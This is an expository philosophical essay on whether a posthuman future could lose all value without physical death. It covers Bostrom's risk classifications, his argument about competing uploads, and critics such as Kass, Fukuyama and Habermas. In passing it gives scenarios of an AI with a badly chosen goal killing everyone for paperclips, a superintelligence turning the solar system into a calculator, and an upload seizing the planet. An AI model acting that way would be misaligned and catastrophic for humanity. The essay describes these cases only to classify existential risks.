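# Could a posthuman future be an extinction of value without physical death?

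## What it means to lose value without dying

An extinction of value is a hypothetical outcome in which a civilization goes on thinking, building and growing while nothing, or almost nothing, of value remains. Nobody has to die for this to happen. Philosophers who study the long-term future discuss it mostly in connection with posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them, with capacities far beyond those of any person now alive. Some of these philosophers hope that humanity will become posthuman, but it could lose whatever made those capacities worth having in the process of gaining them.

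Imagine a society a few centuries from now that is far richer than any on Earth today. Its laboratories make discoveries every hour, its ships reach other stars, and its members trade, argue, compose music and go to concerts. But none of them feels anything, so no one enjoys the music, takes pride in the ships or minds when something breaks.

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2023) gives a more precise version of this picture. Torres imagines an exact copy of the actual world, with the same poems, experiments, bars and sports fans, but in which no one's inner life has any felt quality. The copies behave just as we do, but there is nothing it is like to be one of them, just as there is nothing it is like to be a rock. Philosophers call such creatures philosophical zombies, and call what they lack phenomenal consciousness. Torres, a critic of people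 who look forward to a posthuman future, says most of them would call the copied world worthless.

Consciousness is the clearest example of what could be lost, but it need not be the only one. Someone who thinks that love, freedom or humor makes life worth living can imagine a civilization of fully conscious beings who have lost it.

### Posthumans, uploads and existential risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, recounts how he joined an online group of technological utopians in 1996 and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association a year later. Transhumanists want people to use technology to outgrow the limits of human biology. One reason to take Bostrom's warning about worthless posthuman futures seriously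 is that he wants a posthuman future himself.

In a passage that Torres quotes, Bostrom describes posthumans as "beings with vastly greater capacities than present human beings have". This description mentions only capacities, so a being could fit it without being happy, kind, or conscious.

An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer that emulates the brain's processes. Bostrom's own term is whole-brain emulation, and in his more hopeful moods, Khatchadourian writes, he imagines emulations "with memory and personality intact" that could then expand in countless ways. The technology may be centuries away, if it is possible at all. Uploads come up so often in this literature because they pull apart things that have always gone together: a body can die while something very like the person carries on. (Whether that something *is* the person depends on one's theory of personal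 identity.)

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classifies dangers by scope and intensity to define existential risk. A danger can threaten a single person, a group, or all of humankind and its successors. People can recover from an endurable harm or learn to live with it. A terminal harm destroys its victims or permanently cripples them, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they hoped for. For one person, a car theft is endurable, while a fatal car crash is terminal. But Bostrom also counts some harms as terminal even though their victims survive, including permanent severe brain damage or a lifetime in prison for a person, and permanent enslavement for a people.

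An existential risk is a global, terminal danger whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The unfeeling society qualifies only under the second part of this definition, since intelligent activity continues there at full speed.

Bostrom uses "risk" in a subjective sense. He counts the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not have. By the same standard, a posthuman civilization counts as an existential risk if, on present knowledge, it might lose its value.

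Technical success would not settle whether value survives. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if scientific and technological effort never effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He declines to call this progress, writing that it is "far from a conceptual truth" that more capability makes things go better, and that even a good record so far would not guarantee that the pattern holds. He sorts humanity's possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. This scheme is too coarse for the present question because it would class both a joyful posthuman civilization and an unfeeling one as posthumanity.

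### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The classification that Bostrom gave in 2002 does better, because two of its four classes lie on the far side of the posthuman line.

In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. One of Bostrom's examples is an engineered virus with a long latency and high mortality, which could spread widely before anyone noticed.

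In a crunch, human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity. A world government that banned new technology and held power forever would cause one.

In a shriek, humanity reaches a posthuman future, but one that covers only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. For example, the first uploaded mind might make itself powerful enough to take over the planet, then arrange everything to suit its own odd tastes.

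A whimper is a scenario in which a posthuman civilization arises and then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have disappeared or it achieves only a minuscule part of what it could have. The unfeeling society would be a whimper if its founders could feel and their descendants slowly lost the ability.

Only the whimper, by definition, starts after posthumanity has arrived. A crunch prevents posthumanity, and in a shriek posthumanity arrives but takes a bad form. A bang could in principle happen at any date, but Bostrom's examples, from nuclear war to asteroids, could all happen while everyone is still an ordinary human. A whimper requires a working posthuman civilization that then goes bad. This would make it hard to detect, because a civilization halfway through a whimper might be doing better every year by the usual measures, such as population, wealth and knowledge.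 Two years later, Bostrom proposed a cause in *The future of human evolution*, arguing that unchecked evolution might bring "the gradual elimination of all forms of being that we care about" while intelligent organization carried on.

The whimper is a broader category than the extinction of value. Its definition also covers a civilization of contented people who realize a thousandth of the value they could have, and many of us would be glad to live in one. The extinction of value is the extreme case, in which almost nothing of value is left.

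Bostrom redrew the map in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He dropped posthumanity as the dividing line and put technological maturity in its place, meaning a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The four new classes are these:

- human extinction, in which humanity dies out before it reaches maturity;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity;
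- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later developments ruin them for good.

Bostrom's 2013 scheme keeps the bangs and crunches of his 2002 scheme largely unchanged, as extinction and stagnation. Shrieks become flawed realizations. A whimper becomes a flawed realization if the defect was there when the civilization matured, or a subsequent ruination if things went wrong after a good start. The 2002 scheme had no natural place for a civilization that was worthless from the start of its posthuman stage, since a whimper is gradual and a shriek seems to leave at least a little of something desirable. In 2013 Bostrom described such a case, in which machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence and leave a wealthy, capable civilization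 with no one to experience it, and he classified it as a flawed realization.

### Physical death and moral death

We can call what has happened to the unfeeling society "moral death", though this is not an established term. Moral death is the loss of what gave a person or a species its value, although something continues to exist and act in its place. Physical death is the end of the living body or, for a species, the end of all its members without successors. An extinction of value is moral death on the scale of a civilization.

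The two can occur separately, which gives four combinations.

| | The value remains | The value is gone |
|---|---|---|
| No physical death | People lengthen their lives and sharpen their minds step by step, and still feel, love and enjoy things | The society is rich, busy and brilliant, and no one in it feels anything |
| Physical death | A person's body dies during a brain scan, and a conscious upload carries on with the same memories and attachments | An engineered virus kills every human being, and nothing intelligent comes after |

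The upload case concerns one person, and a counterpart for a whole species would be hard to find. If a species dies physically only when it leaves no successors, anything that carried its value onward would look a lot like a successor. Aliens who happened to live equally good lives would keep some value in the universe, but it would not be ours.

Readers who care about *Homo sapiens* in particular will want to fill in the grid differently. Suppose the last ordinary human died long ago, but happy, conscious posthumans flourish. These readers will say that the species has physically died, although the definitions above don't count it as dead because it has successors.

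The case of the unfeeling society is ambiguous in a similar way. People could have altered their own minds until they were unable to feel anything, or unfeeling machines could have taken over after the last human died. Both histories belong in the same cell of the grid, because intelligent activity continues in each and the grid treats descendants, replacements and altered originals alike. They are still very different events for the people who live through them.

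### Terminal, final and normative extinction

Torres counts at least six kinds of human extinction and uses three of them here. Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, as the dodo did. Final extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* also leaves no successors. Normative extinction occurs when there are successors, but they lack some attribute that one thinks they ought to have.

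If genetic engineering produces a new species of ageless posthumans within a generation or two, and the remaining members of *Homo sapiens* then die out, the extinction is only terminal, provided that the posthumans have everything they ought to have. If machines incapable of consciousness replace us instead, the extinction is still terminal and not final, but anyone who thinks that successors ought to be conscious will also call it normative. Torres classifies the paperclip scenario in the same way. In that scenario, an artificial intelligence with a badly chosen goal kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies and makes paperclips forever. The extinction is not final because the machine outlives us and so counts as a successor, though a bad one.

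Oddly, Bostrom classifies a very similar case as a bang. He imagines that we ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. A bang by definition ends intelligent life from Earth, yet the calculating device came from Earth and is certainly intelligent. Presumably Bostrom either does not count it as life or thinks it too barren to matter. If barrenness is the reason, then the class that looked the most purely physical of the four depends partly on a judgment about value.

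Crunches produce the opposite mismatch. Under a permanent ban on new technology, *Homo sapiens* lives on, so none of the three kinds of extinction has happened, but Bostrom still counts the outcome as an existential disaster. Torres quotes him as saying that permanently ruling out any transformative change in human biology "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

Torres's scheme works less well for people who alter themselves. If everyone now alive lives on for centuries and slowly loses the capacity to feel, no one has died, and it is unclear whether there are any successors. Calling this normative extinction requires treating the later people as successors of the earlier ones. The grid is therefore better suited to the purest case of moral death, though Torres's terms work better for replacement by a new kind of being.

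Torres drew these distinctions to criticize a cluster of ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call TESCREAL. Torres argues that when people in this cluster warn the public about "human extinction", they mean only the final and normative kinds, and that the survival of *Homo sapiens* itself does not ultimately matter to them. The quotations in the article show that Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord would count it as a loss if humanity stayed as it is forever, but not that they are indifferent to the deaths of the people who make up the species. Someone can welcome posthuman descendants and still think it terrible for anyone to be killed along the way. But Torres is right that the term is ambiguous. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, finds that philosophers who write about extinction use "humanity" in many ways, with no clear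 agreement on what it means, so two people can both say they oppose human extinction and still want incompatible futures.

Terminal and final extinction are matters of fact, since an observer with enough information could check whether any *Homo sapiens* or any successors were left. Normative extinction depends on someone's judgment about what successors ought to have. Bostrom is wary of specifying this in detail. He told Khatchadourian to imagine great apes considering whether to evolve into humans and listing, as an advantage, that they could have a lot of bananas. A transhumanist might require that successors have consciousness and a moral status like ours. Someone else might require that they grow old, have parents, or simply be human, and by that last standard even the happiest posthuman future would be a normative extinction.

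## Bostrom's argument that competition could remove what makes life worth living

Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach posthumanity as a type of existential disaster, which he calls a crunch, so he can't accept a proposal to avoid a bad posthuman future by keeping humanity as it is. Transhumanists, as he describes them, see human nature as "a half-baked beginning" that we can learn to remold, and anyone who sees it that way will think it a terrible waste to leave it unchanged forever.

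Bostrom can't recommend going forward without worry either. In 2002 he observed that we would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology. He said technology gives us some chance, but is now also the source of the greatest dangers. One example he gave in 2009 was biotechnology, which might allow someone to design a virus that spreads like influenza and kills like HIV, but could also bring better vaccines and antiviral drugs.

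Uploading presents Bostrom with the same dilemma. An upload would not age, could keep backup copies in case of accidents, and might live through a year of experience in an hour on a fast computer. Few ways of becoming posthuman would appeal more to a transhumanist. But an upload could also copy itself as often as it could pay for the hardware. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that competition in a world full of self-copying minds might eliminate everything that made uploading attractive.

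### The argument in seven steps

Bostrom published an eleven-step outline of the argument in 2002 and described it as a "suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments" rather than a proof. The full 2004 paper has no numbered steps. We can reconstruct the argument from both as follows.

1. Evolution's good record so far gives us no strong reason to expect that it will keep producing what we value.
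2. When agents differ from one another, copy themselves and compete for the same resources, the kinds that put the most into survival, growth and copying spread at the expense of the others.
3. Consciousness, play and love presumably helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that they will do the same for future minds.
4. Many people now live far above subsistence because the economy has grown faster than the population. Once minds can copy themselves, the population could outrun any economy.
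5. The fittest agents under those conditions may have no consciousness at all, or may be conscious and do nothing except dull work.
6. Costly display, which helps to explain why humans make art and play, may not preserve these things among such minds.
7. Eudaemonic agents, who stay conscious and do things for their own sake, would then die out or control a dwindling share of the world's resources. Either would be a disaster.

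Bostrom concludes that if nobody steers evolution, a posthuman civilization may lose almost everything of value even as it becomes ever more complex and capable, and that we have no good reason to be confident this won't happen.

Bostrom's argument is deliberately tentative. He says he is not predicting either of the scenarios behind step 5. He wants to replace trust in evolution with agnosticism, and he thinks we have no strong reason for or against assuming that future conditions will favor such outcomes. He was a little bolder in 2002, when he listed the erosion of our values by evolution as one of two whimpers, along with conquest by aliens, that appear to have "significant probability". He gave no figure for the erosion of values. He wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, but that figure covers all kinds of disaster combined.

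This caution makes the argument hard to refute, because Bostrom already grants that future conditions could favor consciousness and joy, so a critic has to show that they *will*. But it also limits how alarmed anyone should be. Suppose a reader gives even odds to each of four conditions: uploading works, no authority limits copying, unconscious agents are the fittest, and costly display does not preserve consciousness. If the four are independent, the chance of the mindless outcome is one in sixteen, which is plenty to worry about with so much at stake. If the reader instead gives each condition one chance in ten, the chance of that outcome falls to one in ten thousand.

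Bostrom thinks only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution if its default course is bad. He also warned in 2002 that a slow whimper could call for early action, because choices made soon might start a process no one could later stop.

### Why a good record proves so little

Bostrom calls the trust in evolution "Panglossian", after Dr. Pangloss, the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. The past gives this view some support. Life on Earth began without minds and has since produced creatures that feel, speak and reason, and in the last few centuries people have come to live longer, know more and produce far more. Bostrom accepts all this and is willing to call it progress, but he disputes the inference that progress will therefore continue.

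Part of Bostrom's case is that life's past success could be luck. Suppose life begins on a thousand planets, dies out on 999 of them before anyone intelligent appears, and produces intelligent observers on the last. Those observers would look back on billions of years in which life never failed, but this wouldn't show that life nearly always does well, because the other 999 planets never had anyone to look back. This is an observation selection effect, which means that observers can only find evidence compatible with their own existence. Observers in a universe where life succeeds easily would see the same kind of history, so neither group could tell from its history alone which kind of universe it lives in.

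Bostrom allows that a closer look at the details of evolution might get around the effect, though he doesn't attempt one. The effect can cancel a reason for optimism, but it gives us no reason to expect that things will get worse.

Bostrom's other objection is that the good trend in evolution could stop even if the rise of intelligent life had been nearly inevitable. A healthy child, for example, reliably grows taller every year for well over a decade and then stops. To show how the trend might end, Bostrom sets aside sudden catastrophes and cases in which life reverts to simpler forms. In both of his scenarios, society keeps getting more complex, which is the kind of development a Panglossian would welcome.

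### The mindless outsourcers

The scenario begins when some people upload themselves and make many copies. Meanwhile, brain science advances until engineers can split a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work better together and earn more, so there is pressure to standardize.

Uploads then start to outsource mental tasks they used to do themselves. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can rent time on a specialist firm's arithmetic module. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to scan its goals and make its personal decisions. Some uploads would rather keep doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and the others outcompete them.

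Each purchase makes sense to the upload that makes it, and no one ever has to decide to abolish minds. After enough purchases, though, it is hard to say who, if anyone, is still making them.

Bostrom admits that the process might stop well short of this, but he sees no compelling reason to count on it. A math module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit the executive, in which case the most efficient package could be about as rich as a human mind. But the human type of mind may be the best design only for human brains, which can't copy their parts at will or send high-bandwidth signals to parts of other brains. Once both are possible, the best design might be very different from a human mind.

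To consider whether it would matter if something equally complex replaced us, Bostrom looks at complex things that already exist above and below the level of a person. Corporations and states consist of people, yet we generally assume that they have no feelings of their own, and we close them down without regret when they do nobody any good. Below the level of a person, we delete computer code without a thought, and a neurosurgeon who removes a part of the brain that causes epilepsy does not wrong that part. Most of us would care about alien structures roughly as complex as a human brain only if we thought they could be conscious. So there could be what Bostrom calls "an uninhabited society", with structures of every size, some far smarter than anything on Earth today, but no one whose welfare counts.

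The comparison with corporations and code gives good support to the claim that complexity is not enough for value, but much less to the claim that outsourcing would end consciousness. A vast colony of modules might feel something, in which case the society would have at least one inhabitant, and ruling that out would take a theory of consciousness. Still, consciousness would be unprotected in this scenario, because buyers would choose modules for their performance, and if unconscious ones did the job for less, no buyer would have a commercial reason to pay for conscious ones.

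Ten years later, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he called the same society a "Disneyland without children". Its economy and technology would be marvelous, but no one would be there to enjoy them. The image is apt because an amusement park can be in perfect working order without any visitors.

The book places this society at the end of a multipolar future, in which many agents compete and none is in control. *Superintelligence 18*, a guide to this part of the book for an online reading group, explains that artificial minds have to earn wages to support themselves, and in the long run they may not be conscious if consciousness is not the most effective way to earn them.

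The children in the image need not be biological. Bostrom holds that it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, and he would not mourn a world merely because machines had replaced humans. The catastrophe would be if those machines were not conscious and their welfare didn't matter. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper on the ethics of creating such minds, fits this view. It assumes that suitably built AI could be conscious, and it describes digital minds with happy lives, free of pain and disease, as potentially "a wonderful development".

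### All work and no fun

Even if consciousness is advantageous and survives competition, Bostrom thinks we could still lose most of what we care about. Much of the meaning in human life arguably comes from things people enjoy for their own sake, and his examples include humor, love, dancing, friendship, parenting and sport. The dispositions behind these activities were adaptive in our evolutionary past, but in the future the fittest way to live might be non-stop drudgery, with each worker trying to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

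This world sounds better than that of the mindless outsourcers because its inhabitants feel something, but it could be worse if they are miserable, since an uninhabited society contains no misery. Bostrom doesn't claim that the workers would suffer. According to *Superintelligence 18*, his later book leaves open whether emulated minds would be happy to work all the time. They might be, because employers might select people who love their work, happy workers might work harder, and an emulation would not have to put up with injuries. The book also expects that it would often be convenient to copy a worker for a task and then turn the copy off, which in a sense kills a person.

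In one version of the scenario, trillions of workers spend their whole lives improving the eighth decimal of some economic measure and enjoy all of it. People who think pleasure is the only good should welcome this version. Those who think a good life needs friendship, humor or some variety will side with Bostrom, who calls the all-work world radically impoverished even if its workers are conscious. This judgment depends on a more controversial view about what makes a life good, whereas his judgment of the mindless outsourcers needs only the widely shared view that nothing matters in a world without feeling.

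Robin Hanson, an economist who has studied in detail how an economy of emulated minds might work, thinks people are too quick to condemn such lives. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares the critics to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values. Foragers often despised the ways of neighboring farmers, and farmers those of industrial society. Hanson advises people to first study these lives from the point of view of those living them, including what they enjoy and what makes them proud, though he doesn't say that disowning one's descendants is always wrong.

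In the discussion below the guide, Hanson added that a low wage is not slavery. He said that most humans who ever lived were poor, and that poor emulations would have no hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted them, and would live in surroundings we would find luxurious. One participant objected that the luxury could last only if it didn't distract anyone from work, because workers indifferent to it would otherwise outcompete those who cared about it. Hanson agreed that the surroundings couldn't be too distracting, but saw no reason why they shouldn't be luxurious.

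Hanson's advice is good for thinking about the conscious workers, who might well have a different opinion of their lives than we do. It doesn't help with the mindless outsourcers, because they have no point of view from which we could study their lives.

### Slow reproduction and the return of Malthus

These scenarios seem remote partly because people in rich countries now have leisure and money to spare, and the past two centuries have mostly brought more of both. Bostrom replies that we live in an unusual period of evolutionary disequilibrium, in which our inherited desires no longer lead us to do what would spread our genes.

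People want sex, and they want to raise children, but most of them have no great desire for reproductive success as such. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his free time at sperm banks, which very few men do, and couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society stayed as they are for long enough, evolution would probably align people's desires with reproductive success, for instance by spreading a strong dislike of contraception. Culture could do this sooner. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and sees large families as a blessing. The average Hutterite woman has nine children, and the sect has kept growing even though many members leave.

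Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that this could never last, because poor people who became better off would raise more surviving children until there was again barely enough food. He was wrong about the next two centuries. According to figures Bostrom cites, the world economy grew by about 3 percent a year over the three decades before 2009, while the population grew by just over 1 percent. At those rates, average income doubles about every 35 years.

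Biology helps to limit human population growth. A couple can have about one child a year at most, and the child takes a decade and a half to mature. An upload has neither limit. Its copy is an adult from the start, with all the skills of the original, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less.

Suppose the number of uploads doubles every week and the economy doubles every year, faster than any economy in history has grown. After ten weeks there are 1,024 times as many uploads but only about 1.14 times as much wealth, so the average upload has roughly one nine-hundredth of what it had at the start. In practice the copying would slow down long before this, because new copies could not pay for the computers they run on. But it would then be slowing for the reason Malthus predicted, with income near subsistence and no one able to afford many copies. Bostrom argues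 that a welfare program could not prevent this, because a state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let them all copy freely would quickly go bankrupt.

Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that at least some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves, and give up leisure to make more. Their copies would share this inclination. Unless others intervened, the copies would soon make up most of the population, even if most people never chose to live this way.

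An upload with twenty times the income it needs can spend a tenth of it on music and hardly notice, but one with only just enough income to keep running can't spend anything on music without shutting down. Competition could eliminate such hobbies much faster than biological evolution would, partly because uploads can be copied and partly because, as Bostrom points out, they could foresee what competition was going to reward and edit themselves accordingly. An upload that loved music might delete that love as a precaution, years before competition made it necessary.

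Still, near-subsistence income alone can't explain why art and play would disappear, because it has never had that effect on humans. Bostrom acknowledges that our Pleistocene ancestors did many of the "useless" things that we do. If hungry people danced, dancing probably benefited them, and it might benefit uploads in the same way.

### Why costly display may not save art and play

Many biologists think that dancing and the like serve as signals. A peacock's tail is heavy and conspicuous, so only a fit peacock can carry a very large one, and peahens who prefer big tails end up with fit mates. A joke or a poem might advertise a quick mind in the same way, and a lavish party might advertise wealth and good allies. Such signals are trustworthy because they are hard to fake. Posthumans might therefore keep play and consciousness to impress one another, even if they had no other use for them.

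Bostrom can't rule this out, but he gives three reasons for doubting it. Many of the showiest displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads that reproduce by copying have no need of mates. (This doesn't cover everything. Nations compete for prestige too, and one of them landed people on the Moon.)

Posthumans may also have easier ways to prove their qualities. A bank considering a loan relies on statements and certificates of ownership more than on the applicant's Rolex. Auditing firms might one day inspect a mind directly and certify that it has the skills it claims. Such a certificate would be as hard to fake as a peacock's tail, but an honest upload could get one without the effort of writing poetry. This is probably the most serious of the three reasons, since it applies to any quality that an inspector could verify, whether the audience is a mate, an employer or an ally.

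Finally, even a world full of costly display might contain little worth having. Posthumans might signal with something like the song of the nightingale, as Bostrom puts it, or with something more like the croak of a toad. Some human displays are destructive. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth. Young men join in gang violence partly to look tough.

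If art survives only as an advertisement, it can disappear as soon as someone invents a better one. The Panglossian therefore can't simply assume that art will last, though none of this shows that posthumans would give it up.

### Losing ground and dying out

Bostrom argues that fitness-maximizers, agents that put everything into survival, growth and copying, would not deserve the world's resources just because they could make better use of them. He imagines a plague that kills every mammal on Earth. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that a good outcome. Bostrom thinks few people would openly claim that the fitter deserve the resources, but that some may hold related ideas, such as deference to the natural order.

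Fitness-maximizers could outcompete eudaemonic agents in an absolute or a relative sense. In the absolute sense, eudaemonic agents lose their resources until they die out. In the relative sense, they may survive forever and even become more numerous, but their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking. Bostrom gives no figures, but a made-up example shows how much the two outcomes can differ.

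A hypothetical population starts with a million agents, 99 percent of them eudaemonic. The number of eudaemonic agents grows by 1 percent every period. The number of their rivals is multiplied by a factor 2 percent larger, 1.01 × 1.02, so it grows by just over 3 percent every period.

| Periods elapsed | Eudaemonic agents | Fitness-maximizers | Eudaemonic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
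| 100 | 2.7 million | 0.2 million | 93% |
| 232 | 10 million | 10 million | 50% |
| 464 | 100 million | 9.9 billion | 1% |

The eudaemonic agents begin with a lead of 99 to 1, and the lead shrinks by a factor of 1.02 each period. The two groups are equal in size when $1.02^t = 99$, at about $t = 232$. After another 232 periods, the eudaemonic agents are outnumbered 99 to 1. They make up only 1 percent of the total, although they are a hundred times as numerous as at the start.

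All this takes more than 450 years if a period is a year, or about fifteen months if it is a day. Either way, the change would be easy to miss at first, because after 100 periods the eudaemonic agents still make up 93 percent of the population, and more of them are alive than ever before.

Now suppose the total has to stay at one million, while the shares change as before. The eudaemonic agents fall to half a million after 232 periods, to about 10,000 after 464, and to one after about 930. The rivals' advantage is the same as before, but here it leads to extinction in the absolute sense. Growth can postpone this outcome, but probably not forever, since Bostrom notes that the part of the universe we could ever colonize appears to be finite.

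Property rights could also prevent it. If eudaemonic agents own a tenth of the world and no one can take it from them, they can go on doing things like telling jokes there indefinitely. *Superintelligence 18* is fairly hopeful about biological humans for this reason, and expects them to do quite well if they have some capital, don't lose too much of it to theft or trickery, and don't multiply too fast. Bostrom is more doubtful and questions whether eudaemonic agents could hold off much stronger competitors in the long run, though he thinks some might survive even an all-out war over resources by allying themselves with the winners.

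Eudaemonic agents could become a smaller share of the population even as their number grew. In the table, the number of agents leading lives worth living rises from fewer than one million to a hundred million, and none of them need be any worse off. Bostrom argued in 2004 that this would still be a disaster, because the fitness-maximizers would consume space, sunlight and matter "like a ravaging fire" when eudaemonic agents could have put them to better use. In 2002 he had been less definite, writing that whether a relative decline counted as a whimper would depend on the details, particularly how much potential was lost.

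The earlier answer seems closer to the truth, for a reason Bostrom gives in the 2004 paper. He remarks that robots without feelings could in theory be good for eudaemonic agents, even if they owned property and reduced the eudaemonic share, as long as they increased the total resources available. The table doesn't show whether the 9.9 billion fitness-maximizers do this. A eudaemonic share of 1 percent is no loss if they live on resources that nobody else could have reached and trade with their neighbors, but it is an enormous loss if they occupy places where 9.9 billion eudaemonic agents could have lived.

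Bostrom expects the worse case mainly because of space colonization. Property rights protect what people already own, but nobody owns the stars yet. In a race to colonize them, Bostrom writes, selection would favor replicators that use all their resources to send out more probes. Eudaemonic colonists, who take some time to enjoy themselves, might keep all the property they started with but find each new star already taken.

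## The view that losing human nature is itself the loss

Bostrom's scenarios are disasters because the posthumans in them feel nothing, or never do anything for its own sake. Suppose instead that competition stays under control, and the posthumans of the year 3000 are conscious, do things for their own sake, and are healthier, cleverer and happier than any human has ever been. Bostrom would call this a triumph. Some well-known critics of human enhancement would say we had still lost something, perhaps the most important thing we had.

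Transhumanists call these critics bioconservatives. They disagree with one another a good deal, partly because the idea that human nature matters can mean at least three things:

- Human nature has value in itself, so its disappearance would be a loss even if something equally good replaced it.
- Human nature is the basis of equal rights, so anyone who alters it puts those rights in danger.
- Human nature is the condition of the goods we know, so that love, courage and achievement would not outlast it, at least in any form we have reason to want.

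A person can accept one of these without the others. For example, someone might think that being human entitles us to equal rights, much as being a citizen entitles us to vote, but see nothing else valuable in human nature.

### Kass on mortality and the given

Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist who chaired the President's Council on Bioethics under George W. Bush, argues in "L'Chaim and Its Limits" (2001) that we take life seriously because we know it is short. He asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing a quarter more games, and whether a Don Juan would feel better for having seduced 1,250 women instead of 1,000. He finds Homer's gods, who never age or die, shallow and frivolous compared with the mortals they watch. Courage seems to depend on mortality most of all, since someone who can't die can't risk death for a friend.

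This argument is about what the goods we know depend on, but Kass also thinks our nature deserves respect simply because it is given to us. He wrote in 2003 that turning a man into a cockroach would be dehumanizing, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might be too. He asked for respect for "the special gift that is our own given nature", and he doesn't think happiness would make up for losing it. He often points to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are engineered and drugged into contentment. He thinks they are degraded however good they feel.

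Bostrom replied in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) that we are right to refuse many of nature's gifts, which include cancer, malaria and dementia, and that our own nature includes a capacity for cruelty and racism. We therefore can't decide whether to keep something from the fact that nature gave it to us. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues, and Blackford agrees in *Destiny and Desire* (2021), that we can judge human nature to be a mixture of good and bad, so our standard of goodness must be at least partly independent of it. Blackford adds that even if our standards come from our nature, they need not include the value of leaving that nature alone, and evolution may have produced a species whose nature is to change itself.

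This seems right as an answer to anyone who thinks that whatever is natural is good. It is a weaker objection to a more modest view that the political philosopher G. A. Cohen held about valuable things in general. As Davies (2017) explains in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Cohen thought we have reason to cherish a valuable thing that already exists, even if we could destroy it and make something better. Most of us would hesitate to smash a beautiful statue even if a sculptor promised us a finer one. Someone who feels this way about humanity needn't believe that humans are perfect, or better than posthumans would be. But Cohen did not treat this reason as absolute, so a large enough gain could outweigh it. On his view, a happy posthuman world could involve a real loss without being worse on the whole.

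### Fukuyama's Factor X

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more worried about equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he asks what remains of a person once we set aside everything accidental, such as skin color, class, looks and talent. He thinks there must be some essential quality, which he calls Factor X, that entitles every human being to a minimum of respect. In his view, Factor X is the whole that reason, language, moral choice, emotion and consciousness form together in a human being, not any one of them alone. Each of us can become such a whole human being because of a genetic endowment that all members of our species share.

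Fukuyama fears that if biotechnology broke up this shared endowment, enhanced people might claim rights that others lack. He wrote in 2004 that equality might be the first victim of transhumanism. He also thinks our traits are too closely connected for anyone to remove only the bad ones, since people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either.

In his 2005 paper, Bostrom answers by separating two meanings of dignity. One is a moral status that entitles its bearer to basic respect, and the other is a kind of excellence or nobility that people can have to different degrees. He sees no reason why posthumans couldn't have both. Many societies have extended full moral status to people they used to exclude, and the people who already had it did not lose it. He thinks a being's dignity depends on what it is and could become, not on its ancestry.

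Factor X is hard to defend against this objection. If it consists of faculties working together, a posthuman with richer emotions and a stronger conscience would seem to have it too. If it consists of human DNA, Fukuyama needs to explain why DNA should matter so much. His political fear doesn't depend on Factor X, though, because much more capable people might stop treating the rest of us as equals even if their reasons were bad. The lawyer George Annas and two colleagues have warned that the result could be genocide. Bostrom thinks this is alarmist, because people of very different abilities already live together under the same laws.

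This is a danger for a world where humans and posthumans live side by side. If everyone is posthuman and they all respect one another as equals, no one's rights are violated. Anyone who regards that world as a loss has to appeal to something other than equal rights.

### Habermas on being the author of one's own life

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that designing a person threatens equality. In *The Future of Human Nature* (English translation 2003), he says that free and equal people must be able to see their lives as their own to shape. A girl whose parents push her to play the piano can argue with them, give it up or decide that she loves it after all. If they chose genes to make her musical, she can resent their choice, but she had no chance to answer back, and she can never make such a choice for them. Habermas thinks such choices blur the line between what has grown and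 what someone has made. He makes an exception for preventing grave illness, because we can assume that the future person would agree to it.

Birth matters here because it gives each person a beginning that nobody else planned. An Aeon essay comparing Bostrom with the novelist Toni Morrison also puts birth at the center of the dispute. It interprets Morrison's work as a celebration of biological generation and of a future that leaves room for human freedom.

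Habermas's objection would apply even if the designed person were delighted with her life, since it concerns her relation to the people who designed her. But it doesn't apply to adults who enhance themselves, who if anything shape their own lives more than we do.

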